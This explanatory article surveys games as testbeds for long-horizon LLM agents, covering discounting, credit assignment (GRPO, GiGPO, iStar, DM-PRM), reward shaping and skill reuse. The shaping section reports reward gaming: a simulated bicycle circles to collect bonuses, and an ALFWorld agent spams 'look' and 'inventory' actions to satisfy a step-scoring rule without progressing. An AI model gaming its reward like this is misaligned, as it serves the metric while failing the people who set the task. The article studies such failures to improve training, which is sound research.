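# Games as controlled testbeds for long-horizon LLM agents: delayed rewards, recurring subgoals and cheap rollouts

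## What a game offers someone who studies agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent uses such a model in a loop, where it reads an observation, chooses an action and sees the result, until the task ends. People use these agents to write software and search the web, and much of that work takes hundreds of steps. Researchers often test whether an agent can plan far ahead, or learn a procedure and reuse it later, by having it play games such as Tetris, Minecraft and the board game Diplomacy.

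Games appeal to people who study agents mostly for practical reasons. Unlike office work, a game has an agreed score and can be restarted. In *Lmgame Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues say they test language models on games because games have well-defined states, a known set of actions and rewards that a program can verify. The engineer Daphne Cornelisse calls games "microcosms" in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (2026), meaning small, isolated worlds that keep some of the difficulties an agent would meet outside.

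### How an agent plays

A language model only turns text into text, so it needs a harness, the software that supplies its observations, tools, memory and permitted actions. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used a very simple harness to test models on 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. On each turn, the harness adds the game's latest description to the full session history and sends all of it to the model. The model writes brief reasoning and a single command, then the game carries out the command and prints a new description.

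In Candy Crush, the player swaps neighbouring candies to line up three or more of a colour. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a text version with an 8 × 8 board and four colours. The observation is the printed board with a list of the legal swaps, the action is the swap the model chooses, and the reward is the points it earns. In one recorded game, GPT-5.4 first swapped the candies at (5,4) and (5,5), which made a match in the middle of the board. The match cleared, new candies fell and the model earned 15 points. Its fourth move matched only three candies and earned 3 points. The episode (one play of a game from start to finish or to a step limit) ended after 50 moves with 547 points. A rollout is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards from an episode.

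Wu and colleagues define a game formally as an environment

$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{O}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma, T).$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition rule $P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next observation, given the current observation and action. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each such step. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The horizon $T$ is the maximum number of steps in an episode, so $T = 50$ in Candy Crush. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$.

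This definition fits Candy Crush well because the whole board is visible. Many games are partially observable, meaning the observation leaves out something that affects what happens next. In Avalon, a five-player game of hidden roles, a player sees the proposals and the votes but not who is on which side. Two situations can then look identical but turn out differently, so a rule cannot reliably predict the next observation from the current one alone. The usual fix is to add a hidden state that underlies the observations and changes over time. The agent also has to remember either the history of earlier turns or a summary of it.

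### From Atari to players that have read the guide

Researchers had used games as tests for decades, but the common format, in which an agent sees the screen, chooses an action and is rewarded by the score, owes much to the Arcade Learning Environment. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) described it in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. They built it on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console with more than 500 games. Agents had 18 joystick actions, and their reward was the change in score. The emulator ran at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's normal speed, and could save a game at any point and resume it later. Bellemare and colleagues wanted varied, interesting games made by an independent party, so that experimenters could not build their own bias into the test. They tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on fifty others. Learning agents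 beat simple baselines, such as random play, in 40 of the 55. Montezuma's Revenge, a game of climbing and key-hunting, seemed to need planning far beyond their abilities. Five years later, in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) cited well-known successes on the platform, above all the Deep Q-Network, which learned to play from the screen. They also warned that research groups were evaluating their agents in many different ways.

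The Atari agents started with no knowledge of their games, and learning that way takes a lot of play. Craftax, a survival game with a dungeon, has 67 achievements. When Cornelisse let an untrained network act more or less at random for 1,000 episodes, it unlocked only 14 of them. Her trained agent needed 20 billion steps to collect 71% of the available reward. A language model's training data, by contrast, includes manuals, strategy guides and forum threads, so the model can state at once that a wooden pickaxe comes before stone. It does not have to discover the subgoals, the intermediate states on the way to the final goal.

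A game can test whether a model applies its knowledge when it acts. Players have written a great deal about the dungeon game NetHack, yet the best model that Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues tested on it in *BALROG* in 2024 made 1.57% progress. *An LLM Beat NetHack*, a blog post by Kenny (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game on its third attempt in September 2026. Kenny values the game as a test because a model can explain an interaction perfectly well and then fail to apply that knowledge. Hu and colleagues saw the same gap in Super Mario Bros., where a model would plan to jump over a pipe and then misjudge how long to hold the jump.

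Pretraining also undermines the old separation between games for tuning and games for testing, since a famous game is never entirely unseen. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, Hu and colleagues found that models did better when their output more closely resembled the game's transcript. This makes reuse harder to study, because good play in the tenth episode may come from the first nine or from a walkthrough in the training data. Watching the agent play can't distinguish the two, so the experimenter has to compare it with the same agent without access to its earlier episodes.

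### Three conditions for seeing reuse

In this literature, a skill is a reusable procedure of several steps, with conditions for starting and stopping. A skill bank is a stored collection of skills that an agent can search, use and revise. Wu and colleagues trained a player and its skill bank together in a system called COS-PLAY, and in April 2026 they set out what such an experiment needs from its environment. Episodes must be long enough to require several skills in sequence, subgoals must recur across episodes, and rollouts must use little enough compute that the agent can repeatedly play and revise its skills. They argue that games can meet all three requirements in a safe, reproducible setting.

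If any one of these properties is missing, an agent may still reuse skills, but the experimenter cannot see it. If an episode calls for only one skill, an agent that retrieves a stored procedure looks much like one that works out a good move on the spot, and the episode doesn't test whether the agent can choose the right skill at the right moment or switch from one to the next. If subgoals never recur, even an excellent stored skill goes unused, so the agent scores the same with and without its skill bank and appears to have learned nothing. If rollouts are expensive, there are too few of them to separate the effect of stored skills from chance. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran into this last problem in *AgenticSTS*, which uses Slay the Spire 2, a card game with a great deal of chance. Their agent won three games in ten without stored knowledge and six in ten with a layer of written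 skills. With only ten games per condition, the difference gave p ≈ 0.37, meaning that if the skills had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear in more than a third of such comparisons.

The conditions are necessary, then, but I would not call them sufficient.

 在

An agent in a world that never changed could meet all three by replaying a recorded string of key presses. Cheng and colleagues therefore count randomness among their game's strengths, since a memorised route fails when cards are shuffled and maps change. Wu and colleagues list delayed reward among the difficulties that games pose, but a game can demand several skills without it. Candy Crush, for example, rewards the player after almost every move.

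### What "long-horizon" means

Researchers apply the term "long-horizon" both to the 50-move candy puzzle and to a run in which four agents using the model Gemini 4 Argon took more than a day to finish Minecraft (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) proposes more precise terms. It defines horizon as the number of sequential decisions a task requires, context length as the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and long-term memory as a property of the whole system. Any of these can be large while the others are small. The paper also treats human time, which is how long a person would need for the same task, as a separate measure.

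Here is how five games compare on commonly used measures. The NetHack figures combine Kenny's winning run with a remark in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) about how long people take to master the game.

| Game | Actions in an episode | Dependent subgoals | Time | Text the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy Crush (Wu and colleagues) | at most 50 swaps | no fixed chain | not reported | one board and its legal swaps per move |
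| Infocom adventures (Phan and colleagues) | at most 500 commands | a series of checkpoints for each game | can exceed 30 hours for a person | a history that can pass 100,000 tokens |
| Slay the Spire 2 (Cheng and colleagues) | median of 67 strategic model calls, plus about 500 other decisions | three bosses | median of about 80 minutes for the agent | a fresh prompt of limited size per decision |
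| NetHack (Kenny) | 37,140 game turns in one win | not reported | years for a person to master | not reported |
| Minecraft (Faldor and colleagues) | 2,783 programs and about 24,000 model calls, across four players | 13 steps | 27 h 14 min for the agents; median of 45 hours for a person | about 1.35 billion tokens in total |

(A token is a word or a piece of one.)

Action counts depend heavily on what the harness treats as an action. A run of Slay the Spire 2 is barely longer than a game of Candy Crush if we count only strategic calls, but about ten times longer if we count every decision. In Minecraft, a single action might be a program that walks to a place and mines all the iron nearby. Wu and colleagues' version of Tetris lets the agent pick a final position for each piece, where a person would press several keys.

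Counting dependent subgoals avoids that problem, but subgoals vary in size. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) presents a generator of text adventures whose six test games average 19.8 main quest stages, which makes them longer than Minecraft by this measure. Human playing time is no more consistent. The median player takes 45 hours to finish Minecraft's main story, while the speedrun record on a random world is under seven minutes. Token totals depend more on the harness than on the game. The Minecraft total averages roughly 56,000 tokens per call over 24,000 calls, well below the longest histories in the Infocom games, where the harness resends the full history with every call.

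Poor play also lengthens a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The Minecraft players died 605 times, so their 27 hours reflect their mistakes as well as the length of the game. Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions, rather than using a single step count.

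Candy Crush is a marginal case by that standard. Earlier swaps shape the board, but the board is always in view, so an agent that forgot its past moves could in principle play as well as one that remembered them. Minecraft qualifies easily, since the team had to keep track of materials, locations and half-finished plans for hours. For studying reuse, the chain of dependent subgoals is probably the most useful of these measures, because it comes closest to the requirement that an episode require several skills in sequence. But it doesn't measure how long an agent must wait to learn whether a decision was good. In NetHack, an action can have consequences in a distant part of the dungeon, and the player may not discover them for thousands of turns.

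## Delayed rewards: acting now for a payoff much later

Rewards are sparse when most steps earn nothing, and delayed when they arrive many steps after the actions that earned them. A game can have either problem without the other. In a shooting gallery where a target pops up once every hundred steps, rewards are sparse, but a hit depends almost entirely on the shot the player has just fired. Tetris is closer to the reverse, since the player scores regularly but a careless gap near the bottom can end the game fifty pieces later. Sparse rewards give a learner little feedback, while delayed rewards make it hard to tell which action deserves the credit. Many long games have both problems.

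Wu and colleagues print a Diplomacy rollout in which Austria moves a fleet from Trieste to Albania on step 1 and earns nothing. On step 6, the fleet moves from Albania to Greece and earns 1 point. A learner that used only immediate rewards would credit only the second move, although the first put the fleet within reach of Greece.

### How discounting shrinks a distant reward

The return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. In the discounted version, each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$:

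$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 200 steps away counts for $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$ of its value, so an agent that maximizes discounted return will take 1 point now over 7 points 200 steps later. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses $\gamma = 0.95$, which would shrink the same reward to about 0.00004 of its value. The longest episodes in the paper last 50 steps, and a reward on the last step counts for only 0.08 of its value at the first.

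Researchers accept this shortsightedness because distant rewards are noisy evidence of an action's value. The longer the wait, the more other decisions and chance events affect the payoff. Setting $\gamma = 1$ keeps the full value of a late win, but then the learner has to find the few actions that mattered among all those that came before the win.

### One score for two hundred actions

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. It matters most in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it act and then making the actions that led to high reward more likely. A common method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the return from each point in an episode. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. The model attempts the same task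 several times, and each attempt's reward counts relative to the group's average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training then maximizes the average over tasks of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

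The ratio $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Training raises the attempt's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. Clipping removes the incentive to change the ratio by more than $\varepsilon$, and the last term penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

Suppose an agent plays a 200-step game eight times and wins once, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. Every action in the winning rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx +2.65$, even if the agent spent forty steps walking into a wall. All 1,400 actions in the losing rollouts get about −0.38, including any good opening moves made before a later mistake lost the game.

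GRPO can still learn from such crude credit because the errors tend to cancel. An action that doesn't affect the result is as likely to appear in a losing rollout as in a winning one, so its expected advantage is $(2.65 - 7 \times 0.38)/8 \approx 0$. Useful actions appear more often in winning rollouts and gradually build up positive credit. But this averaging takes many rollouts, and longer episodes contain more irrelevant actions to average out. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) notes that when an agent makes one wrong tool call on turn 3, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the wrong call.

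GRPO also needs some attempts to do better than others. If an agent has a 2% chance of success, all eight rollouts fail with probability $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$. Every reward then equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. The same happens when an agent has a 98% chance of success, because all eight rollouts succeed with the same probability.

All-fail groups are common early in training. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the first round, all eight rollouts failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups. The untrained model solved 7.6% of ALFWorld episodes. At that rate, if every task were equally hard, we would expect 8 or 9 ALFWorld groups to fail completely by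 chance, close to the 9 observed.

Basic GRPO uses only an episode's total reward, so it treats a game that gives rewards on every move just like one that gives the same total at the end. Frequent points still help because they make scores vary more between attempts. A group of eight Candy Crush games will rarely all end with the same score, so GRPO nearly always has better and worse attempts to learn from.

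### Comparing moves from the same position

The cleanest way to judge a move is to return to the position before it and try something else. According to Zhang, the experimenter must restore the complete state, including anything hidden from the agent, then play on from each alternative under the same rules. The average difference in final reward is then an unbiased estimate of the move's effect under those conditions. Games that can save and reload make this possible, but branching at each of 200 steps would require a lot of extra play.

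Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, looks for similar comparisons in rollouts the agent has already played:

1. The agent plays eight rollouts of the same task from the same starting state.
2. GiGPO gives each rollout an episode advantage $A^E$, as GRPO does.
3. It finds states that occur more than once, within a rollout or across rollouts, and groups the actions the agent took from each one.
4. It computes the discounted return that followed each action.
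5. It subtracts the average return of the actions in that group, and in one variant also divides by their standard deviation. The result is a step advantage $A^S$.
6. It adds the two to get $A = A^E + \omega A^S$, with the weight $\omega$ set to 1.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in WebShop. In one rollout, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In another, it clicks "Next Page" from the same results and never finds the item. If a purchase gives a reward of 1 and comes one click after the agent clicks the right item, then with $\gamma = 0.95$ the returns are 0.95 for clicking the right item, $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ for clicking the wrong item and 0 for clicking "Next Page". Subtracting their average of 0.60 gives step advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60.

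GiGPO ranks the clicks correctly, but the wrong click still earns positive credit because the agent recovered from it. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the step signal, its sensitivity to small or unbalanced groups. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) responds by giving the step signal less weight where the variation in returns comes mostly from later events.

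Even so, GiGPO improved on GRPO in every test that Feng and colleagues ran. These are the success rates for the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation:

| Environment | Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1% | 75.2% |
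| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 3 billion, with vision | 67.1% | 81.0% |

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In ablations with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Feng and colleagues found that performance dropped when they removed either the episode advantage or the step advantage.

GiGPO depends on states recurring, which happens often in games with a limited number of rooms, objects and board positions. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states in a group of rollouts occurred at least twice. Early in training, some states recurred because the agent played badly, repeating invalid commands or walking in loops. Late in training, most states occurred six to eight times because the eight rollouts had become similar. If all eight also make the same choice from a state, there is little to compare. Where no state recurs, $A^S$ is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

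Two situations can also look the same but differ in ways that matter. An agent at the kitchen counter may have already searched the fridge, and its next move should depend on whether it has. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) therefore uses the agent's recent history when grouping states. Hidden information is harder to handle. Zhang gives an example in which an unseen coin flip determines the agent's action and the reward is always 1. The recorded data are equally consistent with the action helping and with it hurting. Avalon poses this kind of difficulty because players' roles are hidden.

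### Scoring each step directly

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, remove the need for matching states. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model to serve as a scorer. It takes pairs of rollouts on the same task, one better than the other, and trains the scorer to make the better rollout more probable and the worse one less probable, relative to the agent that played them. The reward for action $a_t$ is then

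$$\beta\,\big[\log q_{\text{scorer}}(a_t \mid h_t) - \log q_{\text{agent}}(a_t \mid h_t)\big],$$

where $h_t$ is the task together with everything the agent has observed so far, $q_{\text{scorer}}$ is the probability the scorer gives the action, $q_{\text{agent}}$ is the probability the agent gave it before its update, and $\beta$ sets the scale. If the scorer gives an action a probability of 0.4 and the old agent gave it 0.2, the reward is $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. If the scorer gives it 0.1, the reward is $-0.69\beta$.

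Comparing whole episodes can produce rewards for single steps because the log-probability of a sequence of actions is a sum with one term per action. Training the scorer on the total therefore also sets the term for each action. iStar standardizes these step rewards across all steps in the group, then adds them to the episode advantage, just as GiGPO adds its step advantages.

On Sokoban with images, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.7% success with iStar, 85.9% with GiGPO, and 86.3% with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that served as iStar's base. The WebShop result is less clear, with 86.5% for iStar against 84.1% for GiGPO and spreads of about three points over three training runs. A game's own frequent rewards don't necessarily identify the moves that matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced iStar's rewards with the step rewards built into Sokoban, success in a single run rose only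 from 85.9% to 87.5%, while iStar's rewards raised it to 93.0%.

iStar also works where exact matches are rare. In SOTOPIA, two agents hold a conversation and each pursues a private goal. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised the goal score of a model based on Llama from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues describe these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale.

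The best results since then come from Fan and colleagues' method, DM-PRM, published in December 2026. It sends the record of an episode to an existing model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities, and asks of every step whether it made progress towards the task. If the answer for step $k$ of rollout $i$ is $p_{i,k}$, the step's credit is

$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)},$$

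where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers for all steps in the group. DM-PRM multiplies this credit by a weight and adds it to the usual advantage.

This gives the agent something to learn from even when all eight rollouts fail. In one such ALFWorld group, opening the fridge and taking a potato scored high, while attempts that did nothing scored near zero. Adding DM-PRM to GRPO raised ALFWorld success from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms the agent had trained in and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones. It also raised WebShop success from 59.1% to 72.2%. Fan and colleagues got their highest overall figures, 94.0% in familiar ALFWorld rooms and 75.9% on WebShop, by adding DM-PRM to GraphGPO, a method that builds a graph of the states an agent visits.

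These are large gains, but they come from one 1.5-billion-parameter agent in two environments. The judging model also has to recognize progress, which is easy when the task is to heat a potato but would be much harder in Diplomacy, where a retreat can be the best move.

Other researchers have gone back to using a critic, which doesn't need recurring states either. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) pass credit backward from turn to turn and then divide it among the words within each turn, because their critic's predictions changed mostly between turns. Their method improved on strong baselines in search, tool use and automation, but they did not test it on games.

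### Milestones that help and milestones that mislead

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide learning. A common form is the milestone reward, which the agent earns for reaching a subgoal. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses the environment's output to detect milestones, such as picking up or heating an object in ALFWorld. It then splits each rollout at these milestones and assigns credit within each segment.

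Extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist on a short track. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the cyclist can gain a point by going forward and back, and repeat this forever. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which this happened to a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

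The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged if the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. On the cyclist's track it could rise by 3 with each position closer to the goal. Going forward and back would then cost 2 points in total, exactly as it did before shaping. We can see why this works in general by adding up the discounted extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_T$. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

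$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions can't affect that number, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Ng and his co-authors also showed that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterized all reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

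This scheme can include subgoals. Klassen describes an experiment in which the agent has to collect numbered flags in order before reaching a goal, and the potential rises with each flag. The state has to include the number of flags collected. The potential also has to drop to zero when the episode ends, even if a step limit ends it. Otherwise, an agent could collect a few flags, wait for time to run out and keep the bonus.

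However, a shaping reward that meets these conditions has no effect on basic GRPO. With no discounting, it adds the same constant to every rollout from a given starting state, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group mean. The shaping reward also cancels out of GiGPO's step advantages if it uses the same discount as the returns, because GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state.

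This kind of shaping helps learners that estimate the value of each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several such algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with better initial estimates. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) train a critic to supply the potential from milestones. Methods that assign step credit in other ways lose the guarantee. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that DM-PRM's credit is not potential-based and can change what the agent ends up learning.

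They also show that a plausible scoring rule can make an agent perform worse. As a control, they gave each ALFWorld step a score of 1 if it was valid, had some effect and did not repeat an earlier step with the same result, and 0 otherwise. The agent soon took more "look", "inventory" and "examine" actions, which satisfied the rule but did not advance the task. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded in 11.4% of episodes in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the judging model's scores. Each figure comes from one run, but the gap is wide and the change in behaviour explains it.

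WebShop needed a different correction because an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product. The judging model therefore gave purchases low scores and searches high ones, and the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases with other purchases and searches with other searches.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem in robot soccer, where rewards for getting the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring. Finding milestones automatically doesn't remove the risk. *MileGPO* (2026) infers milestones from successful rollouts and weights them by reliability, because a winning rollout can include states that didn't help. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping term gives the agent something new to exploit.

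Milestones are safer for reporting results than as training rewards. The checkpoints in the Infocom adventures show how far a model got without changing what it learns. A checkpoint score can still mislead readers if the early checkpoints are easy and the one that requires planning comes last.

### Delay when the weights do not change

Many experiments test a finished model without updating its weights. No credit then has to be assigned for training, but delayed rewards still make the game harder. The agent has to remember what it has learned, stick to a plan that has earned no reward yet and recover when something goes wrong.

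How much an agent can remember depends heavily on the harness. Feng and colleagues' prompts include only the two most recent observations and actions, and Fan and colleagues kept those prompts. In one of their test episodes, the task was to put a hot cup in a cabinet. The agent trained with GiGPO kept revisiting the same six places until its 50 steps ran out. With a two-step history, it had no record of most of the places it had searched. But the agent trained with DM-PRM finished the task in nine steps with the same prompts, so lack of memory can't fully explain the failure. The DM-PRM agent may have learned a search order that required less memory.

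The agent trained with plain GRPO failed differently. It eventually reached one subgoal, finding a cup, but then carried the cup around without heating it, which was the next subgoal.

Games differ in whether an agent can undo a mistake. A shopper in WebShop can go back from the wrong product, but a Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner can't pull it out. Sokoban therefore tests whether an agent can foresee mistakes. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 16% to 19% of small Sokoban boards without special training. Mistakes in Minecraft are easier to recover from, and the Gemini team finished the game despite hundreds of deaths.

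A single score mixes abilities such as memory and recovery. To test memory, an experimenter could give the agent a door code at the start of a text game and vary the number of rooms before the door. If the agent does better when the harness repeats the code at the door, it had probably forgotten the code without the reminder. To test recovery, the experimenter could remove a tool halfway through and check whether the agent replaces it or keeps acting as if it still had it.

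### Which games have real delay

The number-merging puzzle 2048 awards points with little delay. Sliding two 64s together makes a 128 and immediately adds 128 points. Building a 2048 tile entirely from 2s earns 20,480 points, half of them from merges that make tiles of 64 or less. A player can therefore score reasonably well with little foresight. Planning still matters, because a player who scatters large tiles around the board will run out of room, but this affects the score only later. Candy Crush is similar, and its short episodes leave little time for a long plan to improve the score.

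Tetris falls in between, since completed rows score immediately and gaps cause trouble later. In Slay the Spire 2, a card that looks weak when the player picks it may decide a boss fight much later. Diplomacy combines occasional gains with moves and alliances that take several turns to produce a benefit. NetHack and Minecraft have the longest delays of the games discussed here, because a player may need an item thousands of steps after finding it. ALFWorld's rewards are sparse, coming only at the end of a task, but its best solutions can be short, as the nine-step cup task shows. Much of the delay comes from the agent's own wandering.

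An experimenter can also add delay to a game that has little of it. In 2048, the training software could withhold all the points until the game ends, then give the total as a single reward. With no discounting, the best strategy would stay the same, and basic GRPO would receive the same totals as before. Learning would be harder for a method that uses individual rewards. Because the rules and the board would be unchanged, any drop in that method's performance would measure the effect of the delay.

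## Recurring subgoals: when reuse is possible and how to detect it

A stored skill is only useful if the agent meets the same kind of subgoal again. To check for reuse, an experimenter first has to say where one skill ends and the next begins. The standard definition comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They extended the idea of an action in reinforcement learning to include options, which are policies that an agent follows for a period of time. An option has the form

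$$o = (\mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta).$$

The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the agent can start the option. The policy $\pi$ chooses actions while the option runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops in state $s$. In Minecraft, an option for collecting wood could start whenever a tree is in view. Following the option's policy, the agent would walk to the tree and break a log, and the option would stop once the log is in the agent's inventory.

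Options reduce the number of decisions in a long game. An episode of 200 steps might consist of five 40-step options, which leaves only five high-level choices to credit or blame for the result. The delay remains, because an agent that discounts rewards still multiplies rewards that come after a $k$-step option by $\gamma^k$. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Shuyang Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills, therefore recommends reporting how many basic actions a skill contains when a skill call counts as one step.

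LLM agents often use a looser version of this definition. In Wu and colleagues' COS-PLAY system, a skill is a short text with a precondition, a plan and criteria for success and for giving up. A scouting skill for Diplomacy, for example, applies at the start of the game or when the player has lost track of its neighbours' plans. It ends when the player has classified the intentions of at least three neighbours, or when someone attacks its home centres. The model still chooses every move and can depart from the plan, so the agent may retrieve a skill without carrying it out.

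### Which subgoals come back

In a small crafting game modelled on Minecraft, the player might have to make either a stone axe or an iron pickaxe in each episode. An arrow means the player needs the first item to get the second, and an asterisk marks a subgoal that recurs in every episode.

```
wood* --> table* --> wooden pickaxe* --> stone*

stone* --> stone axe
stone* --> stone pickaxe --> iron ore --> iron pickaxe
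stone* --> furnace ---------------------> iron pickaxe
```

The iron branch recurs only in episodes whose goal is the iron pickaxe. If the goal were always a stone axe, the agent would never use even a perfect furnace skill, so recurrence depends as much on the experimenter's choice of goals as on the rules of the game.

Some subgoals also recur within an episode. The player needs wood for the table, then for the handle of each tool and perhaps for fuel. But an agent whose prompt contains the full history can copy what it did a few minutes earlier, so a faster second attempt is weak evidence that its skill bank works. Recurrence across episodes gives a cleaner test if the harness clears the history between games and the model's weights stay fixed, because experience can then carry over only through the skill bank.

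Recurrence across games is harder to define. Chopping wood serves the same purpose in Minecraft and Craftax but takes different actions. Advice that applies to both games, such as making a pickaxe before looking for ore, is probably already in the model's training data. The clearest evidence of this kind of transfer comes from robotics. In *SEAR* (2026), language models write control programs for simulated robot arms and keep a library of code. After a move to a different simulator, 52% of the programs by Anthropic's Opus model and 42% of those by Kimi K3 imported old skills. GPT-5.6 Sol imported old skills only three times, and two other models never did. The reused skills were mostly low-level routines for moving and gripping, which a robot arm needs in any simulator.

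### Same subgoal, different surroundings

If a tree always stands ten steps north of the starting point, an agent that replays recorded key presses will seem to reuse a skill, even though its stored policy (in the options sense) ignores the state. If the tree moves three steps east, the recording fails, while an agent with a real wood-collecting skill needs a few extra steps.

The experimenter should therefore change the seed between episodes so that the terrain, the position of the trees and the starting point vary. The rules, the required tools and the test for success should stay the same, because otherwise a drop in performance could mean either that the task became harder or that the skill failed to transfer. For example, a seed that puts the player in a treeless desert turns "collect wood" into a search problem. Running the agent on both old and new seeds helps, since a large gap in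 performance suggests that the bank contains routes through the old maps.

### When a stored skill pays for itself

Storing a skill takes effort. The agent has to write it, test it and describe it well enough to find it later. Suppose that solving a subgoal afresh costs 40 steps, reusing a skill costs 12 and building the entry costs 60. Each reuse saves 28 steps, so after $n$ reuses the net saving is

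$$28n - 60.$$

The agent is 32 steps behind after reusing the entry once, 4 behind after reusing it twice and 24 ahead after reusing it three times.

If the subgoal returns in every episode, the agent reuses the entry enough to make up for the work of building it after three episodes. If the subgoal returns in one episode out of ten, the third reuse takes 30 episodes on average, and there is a 41% chance that it still hasn't happened by then. An experimenter who stopped after ten episodes would expect to see only one reuse and might conclude that the skill bank makes the agent worse.

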